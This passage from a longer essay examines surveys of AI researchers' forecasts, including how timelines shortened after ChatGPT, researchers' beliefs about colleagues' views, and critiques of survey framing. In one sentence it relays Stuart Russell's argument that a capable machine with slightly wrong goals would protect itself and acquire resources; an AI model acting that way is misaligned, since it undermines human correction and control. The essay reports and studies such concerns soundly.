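The change in who was surveyed is the easiest explanation to check. In 2023, AI Impacts added four venues to the original two, NeurIPS and ICML. Researchers from the new venues gave almost the same HLMI date as those from the original two, but the groups' FAOL dates were about six years apart. Because 58% of the 2023 participants had published at NeurIPS or ICML, adding the other 42% would move a simple average for FAOL by less than three years, whereas the actual change was 48 years.

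Comparing venues doesn't rule out a change in who publishes at NeurIPS and ICML. The many people ChatGPT drew into AI could hardly have affected the 2023 survey, though they may have had shorter timelines than the people already there. AI Impacts took its list of researchers to survey from papers published in 2022, nearly all of them written before ChatGPT came out at the end of November.

The regional mix can't account for the shift either. Even if nobody in the 2022 sample had studied in Asia and everybody in the 2023 sample had, the 11-year gap between Asian-educated respondents and the rest would have moved the date by only 11 years. ChatGPT may still have changed which authors responded. Someone newly excited about AI might have answered a survey in 2023 that they would have ignored in 2022, and demographic checks would not detect this.

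Researchers may plausibly have changed their forecasts because they learned from new evidence. GPT-4 could do things in 2023 that no public system could do during the 2022 survey, and it would have been unreasonable to ignore that. Later events also suggest that moving the forecasts earlier was a change in the right direction, since AI reached several milestones well before even the dates researchers gave in 2023. But excitement could have moved the forecasts in the same direction, so the accuracy of the change doesn't show that researchers reasoned their way to it.

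Near and distant forecasts shortened by roughly the same proportion, which could reflect either learning or a change in mood. A researcher who saw one surprising system could reasonably conclude that the whole field was moving faster than they had thought. They could also have become excited about AI and cut every estimate by a third.

Copying is the hardest explanation to test, because the surveys don't record whose opinions respondents had heard and because copying can itself be a way of learning. If a colleague who knows language models well says that GPT-4 came as a surprise, it is sensible for a robotics researcher to shorten their own timeline in response. But if thousands of respondents defer to the same colleague, a survey will count one person's judgment thousands of times. The band around the 2023 curve is narrower because the sample was larger, so it isn't evidence of the bunching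 that copying should produce.

### Earlier dates, but not more worry

Between 2022 and 2023, researchers' forecast dates came closer, but they became less worried on the ESPAI's main question about outcomes. The share who gave at least a 10% chance to extremely bad outcomes from HLMI, such as human extinction, fell from 48% to 38%. The mean probability fell from 14% to 9%, while the median stayed at 5%. If researchers had simply absorbed the mood of the 2023 open letters, which warned that advanced AI might be catastrophic, they should have become more worried.

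The mean probability that researchers gave to extreme outcomes, good and bad combined, fell slightly, and researchers did not become more hopeful. They expected HLMI sooner but also expected its effects to be somewhat less dramatic, which would be odd if a single mood explained their answers.

This question had 559 answers in 2022 and 2,704 in 2023. With samples that large, a fall of ten percentage points is more than four standard errors, so chance is a poor explanation. Incomplete surveys are a better one, because only about three-quarters of respondents answered the question in 2022, while nearly all did in 2023. If all the 2022 respondents who didn't answer would have given less than a 10% chance, the 2022 figure would have been 36% and there would have been no fall. They can't all have been that unworried, but if worried researchers were more likely to reach this question, part of the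 fall comes from who answered it.

Several other opinions hardly changed. In 2022, 59% of respondents thought that people's concerns about future AI were largely or almost entirely due to misunderstandings of AI research, compared with 55% in 2023. Another question asked how likely technological progress is to increase dramatically after HLMI arrives. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that the median answers in 2016 were 20% within two years and 80% within thirty. The medians were the same in 2022 and 2023, even though researchers had come to expect HLMI sooner.

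Most of the increase in support for AI safety research came before ChatGPT's release. The share of respondents who wanted society to give such research higher priority was 49% in 2016, 68% in the summer of 2022 and 70% in 2023. Without the 2022 survey, the whole increase might have been credited to ChatGPT. The change may have come even earlier, because *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), which draws on the 2019 survey, also found 68%. (That survey described AI safety differently, so the match may be partly a coincidence.) There is no comparable figure for the HLMI date from, say, October 2022 that would show whether it had already started to fall.

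Researchers' views on how fast AI should advance may have changed since the 2023 ESPAI, in which 35% chose slower progress and 39% chose faster. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports on a survey in which more than half of the researchers questioned favored slowing or stopping frontier AI development.

Those figures may not show a growing desire to slow down, because the 2023 question was about something slightly different. It asked what rate of global progress over five years would make respondents "most optimistic for humanity's future," assuming every project would change speed equally, and it had no option to stop. A researcher could think slower progress would be better for humanity and still oppose a policy of slowing down, perhaps because they doubt that every country would comply. Neither result shows when researchers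 expect HLMI, since people may want to slow AI down either because they think HLMI is close or because they dislike what AI already does.

### Why ChatGPT's effect can't be isolated

A natural experiment needs a comparison group that the event didn't affect, or at least good evidence of what would have happened without it. The ESPAI has neither, because every AI researcher had heard of ChatGPT by October 2023. The survey measures only a total:

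change in the average answer = effect of ChatGPT + effect of GPT-4 + effect of the letters + effect of everything else + change in who answered

The effects may also depend on each other. GPT-4 might have attracted much less notice if ChatGPT hadn't already made chatbots famous, and the letters were partly a reaction to both. If so, there is no correct way to divide the 13 years among them.

The earlier trend gives a rough but reasonable estimate of how much the HLMI horizon would have fallen anyway. It fell by seven years between 2016 and 2022, or a little over one year per year. At that rate, it would have fallen by about another year and a half before the next survey, leaving more than 12 of the 14 years to be explained by the events of 2022 and 2023. This estimate assumes a steady decline, which two surveys can't confirm. The answers could have stayed flat until 2021 and been falling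 quickly by the summer of 2022. The FAOL horizon had been growing before 2022, so the same method would leave an even larger change to explain.

The 2022 ESPAI closed almost four months before ChatGPT came out. A survey that was open during the release would have been far more informative about its effect, because researchers who answered in the last week of November 2022 could be compared with those who answered in the first week of December, when little else had changed. Even this comparison would capture only first reactions, and a researcher might need months of using a system to decide what it meant.

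More frequent surveys would also help, because they would show whether predicted dates moved earlier after ChatGPT, after GPT-4 or gradually throughout. With only two surveys, fourteen months apart, we can tell that researchers gave earlier dates after ChatGPT, but not that ChatGPT was the reason. ChatGPT and the models behind it probably did contribute.

### Following the same people

In a panel, the same people answer both times, so new respondents can't have caused a change in the results. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026) makes this point about published forecasts, where an aggregate can move just because different people are contributing to it.

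Panels can also measure change with fewer people. Write σ for the standard deviation of individual answers and r for the correlation between a person's answers in the two waves. The sampling variance of the estimated change is then

two separate samples of N people each: 2σ² / N

the same n people asked twice: 2σ²(1 − r) / n

Suppose, for illustration, that the correlation r between the same people's answers in the two surveys is 0.8. A panel of 200 people would then measure change as precisely as two separate samples of 1,000 people each. This advantage depends on people having fairly stable views. If they improvise their answers each time, r is close to zero and the panel is no more precise than two separate samples of 200.

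The 2019 survey included a small panel of this kind, because the team contacted people who had answered in 2016. Their combined 50% date for HLMI moved from 2062 to 2076, so their horizon grew from 46 years to 57. New samples gave almost the same date in 2016, 2019 and 2022. The returning group was too small for the change to be statistically significant, so it may be noise. Still, averages can stay almost flat across surveys even if individual respondents change their forecasts considerably.

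The Forecasting Research Institute runs a much larger panel, LEAP, and in 2026 repeated a question from its first wave, nine months earlier, about how much AI will affect society by 2040. The answers don't give an arrival date. Panelists assigned probabilities to the levels of a scale that the statistician Nate Silver devised to rank technologies. Credit cards are at level 7 ("technology of the decade"), electricity is at level 8 (technology of the century), agriculture is at level 9 (technology of the millennium) and the rise of humans is at level 10.

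| Group | Average expected level, summer 2025 | Average expected level, spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

The figures for experts and superforecasters come from the 264 people who answered both times. A repeated cross-section could have produced the same averages, but it would not have shown how individuals changed their forecasts. About 74% of participants stayed within one level of their earlier forecast. Another 15% moved up by more than one level, expecting more from AI than before, and 11% moved down by more than one level, expecting less.

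Some of that movement is probably noise, since people who had forgotten their first answer and made up another would also move in both directions. But noise alone should roughly cancel out, and the averages of all three groups rose. The rise was largest among superforecasters, who started well below the experts and ended close to them. The evidence may have persuaded them, or they may have moved toward the experts' view.

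In the same LEAP wave, the median expert gave 2050 for artificial general intelligence (AGI), three years later than the ESPAI's 2047, but this isn't an update of the ESPAI's date. LEAP's definition covers only non-physical work, and panelists gave the date assuming that AGI arrives before 2100. The median expert put the chance of that at 80%, so the overall probability by 2050 is closer to 40% than to 50%. Interpolating between the published quartiles puts the overall 50% date at about 2057. The Forecasting Research Institute doesn't present the AGI question as a repeat, so the answer can't show whether these experts' timelines have shortened.

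Over time, a panel may become less like the field it came from. People drop out, and those who stay may be more interested in AI than those who leave. Answering questions about AI every month also makes members think about it more than their colleagues do. LEAP began two and a half years after ChatGPT came out, too late to record how its members first reacted.

Individual forecasters who publish their reasons give the clearest view of why a date moved. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) forecast when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In three months, Daniel Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland's moved by a similar amount. After adding results from new models, they had concluded that the length of software tasks AI can complete was doubling about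 every four months, down from their earlier estimate of five and a half. Kokotajlo had also reduced the length of task he thought AI would need to complete, from three years of human work to one, because he found the model Claude Opus 4.6 so impressive.

Most of those reasons are measurements that a critic could check, but the last is closer to an impression. Both forecasters had also moved their AGI dates later during 2025, so they weren't simply moving them earlier with every update. Two professional AI forecasters can't represent thousands of conference authors, but the ESPAI could use their method by contacting some past respondents again, showing them their old answers and asking what had changed their minds.

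## What researchers believe their colleagues believe

A researcher who moves a forecast earlier because colleagues have done so is relying on an impression of what those colleagues think, which may be wrong. Such an impression is a second-order belief, meaning a belief about what other people believe. The prediction that machines will outperform people at every task by 2047 is a first-order belief, while the belief that most people in the field expect this is second-order. Researchers can all know their own views and still be badly mistaken about what their colleagues believe.

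One such mistake is pluralistic ignorance, in which many people privately hold a view and wrongly think that few others do. The standard demonstration is Deborah Prentice and Dale Miller's *Pluralistic Ignorance and Alcohol Use on Campus* (1993). They asked Princeton undergraduates how comfortable they were with drinking on campus, and how comfortable they thought the average student was. The students rated themselves less comfortable than the average student, which can't be true of students as a whole. Students with doubts kept quiet, so others with doubts wrongly thought that few people shared them.

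The opposite mistake, false consensus, is to overestimate how much others share one's view. Researchers in a field can make both mistakes, on different questions.

### Loud minorities and quiet majorities

Listening to what researchers say in public can't reveal either mistake. If 10% of a field holds a view and all of them talk about it, a listener hears it from a tenth of the field. The listener would hear it from just as many people if 60% held the view and only one in six of them spoke up.

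By 2017, the risks of AI seemed to have become a mainstream concern among researchers, but Grace wrote that year that it was hard to tell from voiced opinion alone whether this was "a loud minority or the vocal tip of an opinion iceberg." The 2016 ESPAI gave her some evidence that the concern was widely shared. Respondents read an argument by the computer scientist Stuart Russell that a capable machine with slightly wrong goals would try to protect itself and acquire resources. Two-thirds rated the problem at least moderately important. A survey can count people who would never raise the subject themselves, but only if they respond.

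The 2016 ESPAI roughly measured what researchers think their colleagues believe by asking respondents how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about when HLMI will exist. More than half chose "not much" over a moderate amount or a lot. But respondents' predictions varied widely, so Grace concluded that researchers don't seem to be aware of how much they disagree.

That looks more like false consensus than pluralistic ignorance, but the evidence is weak. Someone who expects HLMI in 30 years may answer "not much" even if a typical colleague expects it in 45. Grace's conclusion is also about how widely respondents thought views varied across the field, while the question measured how far they thought their own views were from a typical colleague's. A respondent could correctly place themselves near the middle of the field while knowing that many others are far from it.

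### Asking researchers to predict the results

A more exact method is to ask people for their own view and what share of their peers will agree with it, then compare the two. The philosophers David Bourget and David Chalmers did this for their own profession in the PhilPapers Surveys, which began in 2009. They asked philosophers where they stood on 30 disputed issues, and ran a separate "metasurvey" in which people predicted the results. They suspected that a field's received wisdom may rest on "what most people think most people think." *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) quotes this passage at length. In *What Do Philosophers Believe?* (2014), Bourget and Chalmers reported that philosophers as a whole were quite inaccurate about how popular each position was, even though they argue for their positions in print.

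Michael and colleagues copied the idea for natural language processing (NLP), the part of AI that deals with human language. They ran the NLP Community Metasurvey in May and June 2022, a few months before ChatGPT came out. Respondents agreed or disagreed with 32 statements on a four-point scale with no neutral option, though they could decline to take a side. After each group of statements, they predicted what share of active NLP researchers would agree with each one, choosing from five bands (0–20%, 20–40% and so on). Researchers counted as active if they had co-authored at least two papers at the field's main venues in the past three years. Of the 6,323 people who met this definition, 327 (about 5%) completed the survey.

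The table shows some results from the version that Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2023) published the following year. They averaged the predictions by treating each band as its midpoint.

| Statement (shortened) | Average prediction | Actual agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling up existing techniques will be enough to solve practically any important NLP problem | 47% | 17% |
| NLP should draw more on fields such as cognitive science | 53% | 82% |
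| The field focuses too much on benchmark scores | 65% | 88% |
| A top-five system in 2030 will probably draw on linguistics or cognitive science | 42% | 61% |
| AI could plausibly change society this century as much as the Industrial Revolution did | 57% | 73% |
| AGI should be a significant priority for NLP researchers | 56% | 58% |
| Recent large-scale models are significant steps toward AGI | 57% | 57% |
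| AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century as bad as nuclear war | 37% | 36% |

The biggest gap was on scaling, the idea that more data and computing power would be enough. Researchers thought their field was almost evenly split, but five out of six of those who took a side rejected the idea. Michael and colleagues suggest that popular discussion of ever-larger models didn't reflect what the field thought. (Whether the field was right is a separate matter.)

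Respondents still predicted, on average, that a slim majority would reject the scaling claim, so it isn't quite a case of pluralistic ignorance. The statement about top-five systems fits the definition better, because a majority agreed with it while the average prediction was that only a minority would. Confirming this would require the predictions of only those who agreed, but the published averages include everyone's.

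Researchers' predictions of their colleagues' views on AGI were almost exactly right. Michael and colleagues conclude that the community knows AGI is controversial, and that a paper that takes either side for granted will lose much of its audience. I expect that publishing such figures also affects what researchers feel able to say.

The close match on AGI is weaker evidence than it looks. People with no idea what their colleagues think tend to guess near half, which is nearly right whenever a field is evenly split. The statement about catastrophe is a better test, because only 36% agreed and the average prediction was 37%.

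Someone who chose the middle band, around half, for all 32 statements would have missed by about 17 percentage points on average, which is better than most respondents did. Michael and colleagues grouped respondents by how confident they were in their predictions, and even the most accurate group missed by 18.5 points. The "completely confident" group did worst, at 20.9. The average of everyone's predictions missed by only about 12 points, so respondents collectively knew something about their field, even though a typical individual's guesses were of little use.

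Some of the gaps could come from the sample, because respondents were predicting the views of all 6,323 researchers and the actual figures come from 327. People in the United States made up 58% of respondents but only 35% of the members of the field's main association. On whether a model trained only on text could understand language, 61% of US respondents agreed, compared with 51% overall, which implies about 37% elsewhere. Reducing the US share to 35% would lower the overall figure to about 46%. That is a change of only five points on a question that divides regions sharply, which suggests that geography can't explain a 30-point gap on scaling. Other differences are harder to check. For example, 37% of respondents heard about the survey on Twitter, and Twitter users may hold different views from other researchers.

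### Accurate guesses that require no knowledge

Unlike the NLP survey, *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) asked for dates, but for a different milestone, when an AI system will have experiences of its own, such as seeing or feeling pain. The survey, run in May 2024, covered 825 US adults and 582 AI researchers who had published at any of the six venues used to recruit for the 2023 ESPAI.

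The survey also used the ESPAI's two answer formats, so some respondents gave probabilities and others gave years. Each respondent then guessed the median answer among researchers and the median answer among the public. The table gives the median guess, with the actual median in brackets.

| Who guessed | Whose answer they guessed | Chance by 2034 | Year of a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers | Researchers | 50% (25%) | 2050 (2050) |
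| Researchers | Public | 50% (30%) | 2040 (2050) |
| Public | Researchers | 50% (25%) | 2035 (2050) |
| Public | Public | 40% (30%) | 2050 (2050) |

When giving probabilities, researchers overestimated their colleagues' confidence by a factor of two, but when giving years, they estimated their colleagues' views exactly. Beliefs about colleagues' views therefore seem to depend on the answer format, as the forecasts do, though Dreksler et al. say they can't tell whether the format or the topic produced the pattern.

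Neither result shows much about how well researchers know their colleagues' views. A guess of 50% is again what someone with no idea might choose. If every respondent assumed that others agreed with them and guessed their own year, the median guess would match the median answer exactly, so the medians can't distinguish false consensus from accuracy. One way to tell them apart would be to check whether people who gave early dates also guessed early dates for their colleagues.

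The guesses about the other group are more informative, because people can't have made them just by repeating their own answer. Researchers and the public both gave 2050 for conscious machines, but each group thought the other would give an earlier year. Researchers expected the public to say 2040, and the public expected researchers to say 2035.

### A share of panelists is not a probability

The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, LEAP, shows how easily even the people who run a survey can confuse a second-order belief with a first-order one. In the panel's first wave, in summer 2025, members read three scenarios for AI at the end of 2030. In the "rapid" scenario, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize and does years of research in days or weeks. In the "slow" one, it is a useful assistant but doesn't transform society. The Institute then asked members to predict what percentage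 of LEAP panelists would choose each scenario, at the end of 2030, as the best match for what had happened. The average expert answered 23% for rapid and 28% for slow, which leaves 49% for the moderate scenario in between.

When the Institute published the results in November 2025, it presented these figures as probabilities in both its report and its announcement, *Introducing LEAP*. It wrote that the average expert saw "a 23% chance" of rapid progress.

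In *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, Bouchard (2025) first objected to the scenarios. Even the slow one had AI handling about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and none described a future in which progress stalled. A few days later, Bouchard raised the more basic problem that panelists had predicted a share of votes rather than a probability. A forecaster who expects a candidate to win 55% of the vote might put that candidate's chance of winning at 70% or 90%.

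A formula shows what the question measured. Let p be a panelist's probability that progress will really be rapid. Let a be the share of the panel they expect to choose "rapid" if it is, and b the share they expect to choose it if it isn't. The share they should expect on average is

expected share = p × a + (1 − p) × b

Three panelists with very different views could all have answered 23%. The figures are invented.

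| What the panelist expects of colleagues | a | b | p | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| They will nearly all judge correctly | 95% | 5% | 20% | 23% |
| They will often disagree | 80% | 20% | 5% | 23% |
| Many won't recognize rapid progress | 60% | 5% | 33% | 23% |

The Institute's original wording would have been right only if every panelist expected the whole panel to judge correctly. In that case, a is 100%, b is zero, and the expected share equals p.

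Even this assumes that panelists gave the average of the shares they thought possible. Someone in the first row who instead gave the share they thought most likely would have answered 5%, because they think progress probably won't be rapid. Others may have missed the reference to panelists and given their own probability of rapid progress, and the answers don't show which of the three each panelist gave.

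Connacher Murphy, who co-wrote the report, defended the question in a reply to Bouchard. Reasonable people may disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true, so the Institute planned to let the panel decide, which would allow it to reward accurate forecasts. That is a good reason to ask the question, but it doesn't make the answers probabilities. Murphy at first agreed only to add that the scenarios were the "best matching" of three, and maintained that the figures could count as probabilities. Between November 20 and December 2, 2025, the Institute corrected both texts, which now say that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will say the world most closely resembles the rapid scenario.

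The corrected figure measures what the experts expect their colleagues to conclude in 2030, after five more years of evidence. It does not measure the experts' own forecasts of AI progress or what they believe their colleagues think today.

In its 2026 wave, the Forecasting Research Institute used a better format for its AGI question, asking panelists for the probability that more than half of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Because only the majority counts, a few dissenters no longer distort the answer. With this format, the panelist in the second row above, who expects an 80–20 vote either way, would give a 5% chance of a majority for "rapid", the same as their chance of rapid progress.

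The question is still about a vote. The median expert's 80% chance of AGI before 2100, and the accompanying 2050 date, are strictly forecasts of when colleagues will be convinced that AGI exists, although the Institute's heading presents them as forecasts of AGI itself. If panelists expect several years of argument over whether a system qualifies, they expect AGI itself that many years before 2050.

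## How published results affect what can be said

A published survey can correct researchers' mistaken beliefs about what their colleagues think, which may change what they are willing to say. Someone who thinks HLMI could arrive within 20 years, but has kept quiet for fear of looking foolish, may speak up after reading that many colleagues agree. This can happen even if the survey's forecasts are wrong.

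When a survey shows that a view is common, everyone learns that everyone else knows this too. People then risk less by voicing it.

Suppose that six of the ten people in a department privately think HLMI could come within 20 years, and that each believes nobody else does. If AI Impacts wrote to each of them in confidence with the true figure, they would all learn that others agreed. But each might still expect to be laughed at for saying so, because colleagues who privately agreed might laugh along to protect their own reputations. If all ten have read the figure in the same newspaper, nobody can assume that the others haven't seen it, so laughing becomes riskier. Philosophers and economists call this common knowledge, which means that everyone knows something, knows that everyone else knows it, and so on.

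Some of the best evidence that such corrections work comes from outside AI. In *Misperceived Social Norms* (2020), Leonardo Bursztyn, Alessandra González and David Yanagizawa-Drott found that most young married men in Saudi Arabia privately supported women working outside the home, but underestimated how many other men did. When the team told a randomly chosen group the true figure, those men became more willing to help their wives look for work, and months later their wives were more likely to have applied for a job.

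AI researchers may learn less from having their beliefs about colleagues' views corrected. By mid-2022, natural language processing researchers' average guess about their colleagues' views on AGI was already almost exactly right.

People ran timeline surveys partly for this purpose before the ESPAI existed. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports a survey from 2012–13. Müller and Bostrom write that some people worried about advanced AI arriving within decades while others ignored the issue or considered it science fiction, and they wanted to clarify "what the distribution of opinions actually is." Their median respondent gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2040–2050.

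Grace gives a similar reason for running the ESPAI. In TIME's 2024 profile *Katja Grace*, she says that "the loudest five AI researchers on Twitter" give quite a different picture from the field as a whole. The team behind another survey of AI researchers, quoted in Tech Brew (2025), similarly wrote that a few powerful people were drowning out a wide range of views.

### Grace's case for hearing unreliable guesses

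In the AI Impacts methodology FAQ, Grace relies on the surveys as a measure of what researchers think. Grace argues that even if researchers' guesses are unreliable, honest reports of them refute the reassuring claim that nobody who works in AI worries about it threatening humanity's survival. Grace concludes that confidence in safety was the wrong default and that the concern deserves serious investigation.

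One worried researcher is enough to refute the claim that nobody in the field is worried, without a survey. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving (2026) puts the chance that everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI at about 50%. A survey is needed to answer the weaker claim that only a handful of eccentrics are worried.

Grace and colleagues report that in the 2023 survey, 58% of the 2,704 people who answered gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes from high-level machine intelligence, such as human extinction. That is about 1,570 people. Even if all the others among the 18,459 researchers who could have received the invitation were entirely unworried, these 1,570 would make up 8.5% of the total. Grace and colleagues go further and call the concern "widely held" in the field, which is true only if the people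 who answered are fairly typical.

In the 2023 survey, half of the researchers who named years gave HLMI at least a 50% chance of arriving within 20 years, so nobody can fairly dismiss that view as one that no serious researcher holds. The same is true of more sceptical views, since half of those who gave probabilities put the chance of HLMI within 40 years at 50% or less.

Sceptics may now need that protection more. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) describes the risk of AI escaping human control as "once the stuff of science fiction" but now a more pressing concern. In the poll it reports, 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast. Few people in 2026 could believe that nobody is worried about AI, so refuting that claim matters less than it did.

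A survey can show that a view is common, but not that it is true. Most geologists in the 1930s rejected the idea that continents move, and a survey would have correctly shown that this was a minority view. Similarly, a survey can show that 2047 is a respectable date to mention, but that doesn't make the date more likely to be right.

We also can't infer from a widely shared concern what researchers think should be done about it. In 2023, 54% of respondents rated the problem Stuart Russell describes, in which capable machines have slightly wrong goals, as very important or among the most important in the field. But respondents didn't generally think it was more valuable to work on today than other problems in AI.

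A survey can also make a minority harder to see when its results are misreported. A TIME profile said that AI researchers "all agree on the need to prioritize AI safety research," but 70% wanted society to prioritize it more. A researcher in the other 30% who read the profile would have gotten the false impression that no other researcher shared their view.

### The charge that the survey creates the opinion it reports

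If publishing a result makes a view easier to voice, the people who write the questions help decide which views benefit. Several researchers think AI Impacts has used this power badly.

Thomas Dietterich, who declined to take the 2023 survey, told Scientific American that many of its questions came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective." He objected in particular to questions that required respondents to assume HLMI will be built, which not every AI researcher takes for granted. Once respondents accept that assumption, he said, almost any result could support alarming conclusions.

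A little arithmetic shows why the assumption matters:

chance of catastrophe from HLMI = chance that HLMI is ever built × chance of catastrophe if it is

Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 10% chance that anyone will ever build HLMI, and a 5% chance of catastrophe if someone does. The chance of catastrophe from HLMI is then 0.5%. The survey records 5%, and a journalist who leaves out the assumption that HLMI is built overstates the researcher's estimate tenfold.

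Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in the survey and later regretted it. Van Erven told Scientific American that the survey encourages "baseless speculation about human extinction" without specifying how it would happen, what the AI could do or when. Van Erven thinks such vague ideas are dangerous because people use them to draw attention away from more urgent, existing problems.

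Other critics point to who funds the research. Grace and colleagues list Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and Scientific American adds Effective Altruism Funds. Some of AI Impacts' backers promote effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with the resources available and increasingly treats AI as a threat to humanity's survival. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communications researcher who has studied the movement's AI campaigns, said that more and more people are reconsidering "letting effective altruism set the agenda" for the industry and its regulation.

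A few people decline to take these surveys because of the effects they expect the results to have. In 2024, AI Impacts gave non-respondents a link to explain why they didn't want to take part. Twelve people out of tens of thousands used it. Two of them gave reasons that included wanting to keep such research from encouraging advocacy for slowing AI down and attention to long-term risks at the expense of "systemic problems."

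The combined charge is that the survey helps create the opinion it reports. A researcher who has never thought about human extinction might be asked for its probability and type 5% because zero seems arrogant. Journalists would then report that AI researchers see a 5% chance of extinction. Other researchers would read this, come to see extinction as a respectable worry, and have a number in mind when they took the next survey. The worry would have spread through the field without anyone examining new evidence. This is a serious possibility because so many respondents seem to improvise their answers.

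A survey with a different question can produce a very different headline. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* covers an open question from the survey by O'Donovan and colleagues, "What worries you most about AI?" The article's full title includes the answer, "Our survey suggests not." Like Grace, the team values the answers as evidence of researchers' perceptions, not as predictions.

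The two results are compatible, because someone can put a 5% chance on extinction and still worry most about misinformation. The ESPAI data suggest that many researchers do. Respondents rated how much concern eleven scenarios deserve over the next thirty years, and 86% thought AI spreading false information deserved substantial or extreme concern. A catastrophe caused by a powerful AI system with badly set goals ranked seventh by the share who chose "extreme." Researchers who have seen only the headlines about extinction will have the opposite idea of which worry is normal in the field from those who have seen only that article's headline.

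### How far Grace's replies go

Grace says in the AI Impacts FAQ that funding for this kind of work has been easy to find, so the team has little reason to please any funder. Much of the money raised for the survey goes to paying respondents, to reduce bias. She thinks it would be odd to spend about $100,000 on reducing bias and then feel obliged to put it back in.

This is a good answer to anyone who suspects the team of adjusting its results, especially since the questions and anonymized data are public and Adamczewski has rerun the main analysis. It doesn't answer Weiss-Blatt's complaint, because funders can influence a field's agenda by choosing which surveys to pay for, even if nobody alters the answers. Surveys about advanced AI get funding easily, which fits that complaint fairly well.

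The vague invitation makes it less likely that worried people will be overrepresented in the survey, but it doesn't change the effect of publishing the results. The two aims also conflict somewhat, because a survey must be well known to change what people feel able to say, and a well-known survey can't easily hide its subject. So far the problem looks small. Only four respondents mentioned Grace by name in their 2024 comments, and the median probability given to extremely bad outcomes was already 5% in 2016, when AI Impacts was almost unknown.

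The 2016 figure also limits how far the survey can be accused of creating its own results. Headlines about the ESPAI can't have produced the first 5% median, because there hadn't been any yet, but they could have helped keep the median at 5% in later waves.

Grace suggests that people who refuse on principle might make up about 10% of non-respondents, though she thinks this unlikely and says the effect would be small even then. The 2023 figures support her view that the effect would be small. The response rate was 15%, so these people would be 8.5% of everyone invited. If they had all given extinction no chance, and the other non-respondents thought like the respondents, the share giving extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance would fall from 58% to 53%, and the median would still be 5%.

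Grace answers the complaint that the survey dwells on extinction by pointing out that half the respondents rated everyday risks, such as misinformation and inequality, before any question mentioned extinction. She told Scientific American that questions about existential risk shouldn't crowd out everything else, but that at least one survey should ask them. The ESPAI therefore doesn't ignore present harms. Her answer doesn't do much to address van Erven's worry about attention, because the headlines in January 2024 were nearly all about the 5%. But Grace and her coauthors don't write the headlines, and their paper's abstract covers both kinds of risk.

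Dietterich is right that the question he had in mind told respondents to assume high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), but the 5% figure doesn't depend on that assumption. Respondents also answered one of three questions about AI causing human extinction or a similarly severe loss of power, none of which told them to assume HLMI. The medians for these questions were 5%, 10% and 5%.

The 10% is also awkward for Grace because it came from the question that named a cause, human inability to control AI. Losing control is only one way AI could cause extinction, so this probability should be no higher than the one for extinction from AI in general, yet it was higher. Part of the difference may be chance, since similar shares gave at least 10% on the two questions, 51% on the narrower one and 47% on the broader one. Still, if naming a cause makes people more worried, the critics are right to pay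 attention to how the questions suggest scenarios, and Van Erven's request for a specific mechanism might raise the numbers rather than lower them.

The objection is weaker when applied to the dates. Respondents could answer the HLMI timing question without assuming that anyone will build HLMI, and some answered "never." The analysis introduces that assumption by fitting gamma curves, which eventually approach 100%. A respondent who gives HLMI a 40% chance within 40 years and thinks it may never come still gets a curve on which it almost certainly arrives.

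### When a forecast changes what it describes

Sociologists have studied for decades how predictions about a technology affect the technology. *The Sociology of Expectations in Science and Technology* (2006), by Mads Borup, Nik Brown, Kornelia Konrad and Harro van Lente, reviews this work and argues that shared expectations attract investment, give people roles, and make some projects look legitimate and others pointless. Moore's law is the usual example. Gordon Moore predicted in 1965 that the number of components on a chip would keep doubling. Chip companies came to plan around that pace, each investing to keep up with what it expected of the others, and their spending helped make the prediction come true.

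A published date for HLMI could have the same kind of effect. A student who reads that machines may match people at everything by 2047 might choose AI over chemistry, a foundation might pay for safety research, and an investor might buy more chips. Extra money and talent would bring HLMI closer, which could help the forecast come true. But an early date might also persuade governments to restrict AI, which would delay HLMI and could make the forecast wrong.

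To show that timeline surveys have this effect, someone would have to trace decisions back to them. A foundation's internal papers might cite the 2047 date as a reason for a grant, or new doctoral students might say what persuaded them to choose their subject. An experiment like the Saudi one would be much better evidence. AI Impacts could show the previous wave's results to a random half of its respondents after they finish the survey, then check a year later whether that half had spoken publicly about timelines or changed research topic more often than the rest. Showing the old results to another random group before the questions would test whether seeing a published date shifts new answers toward it.

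The surveys clearly get attention. Grace notes that the first was the 16th "most discussed" paper in the world in 2017. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* still repeated the 2047 date, and the 13-year shift that preceded it, in April 2026. But repeating a date doesn't show that anyone has moved money or changed jobs because of it.

Writers use surveys to argue that a view has become respectable. Sandle cites one as a sign that unease about the pace of AI "is no longer confined to a small group of safety campaigners." A single survey can show that unease extends beyond campaigners, but "no longer" implies a change, and showing that requires an earlier survey for comparison.

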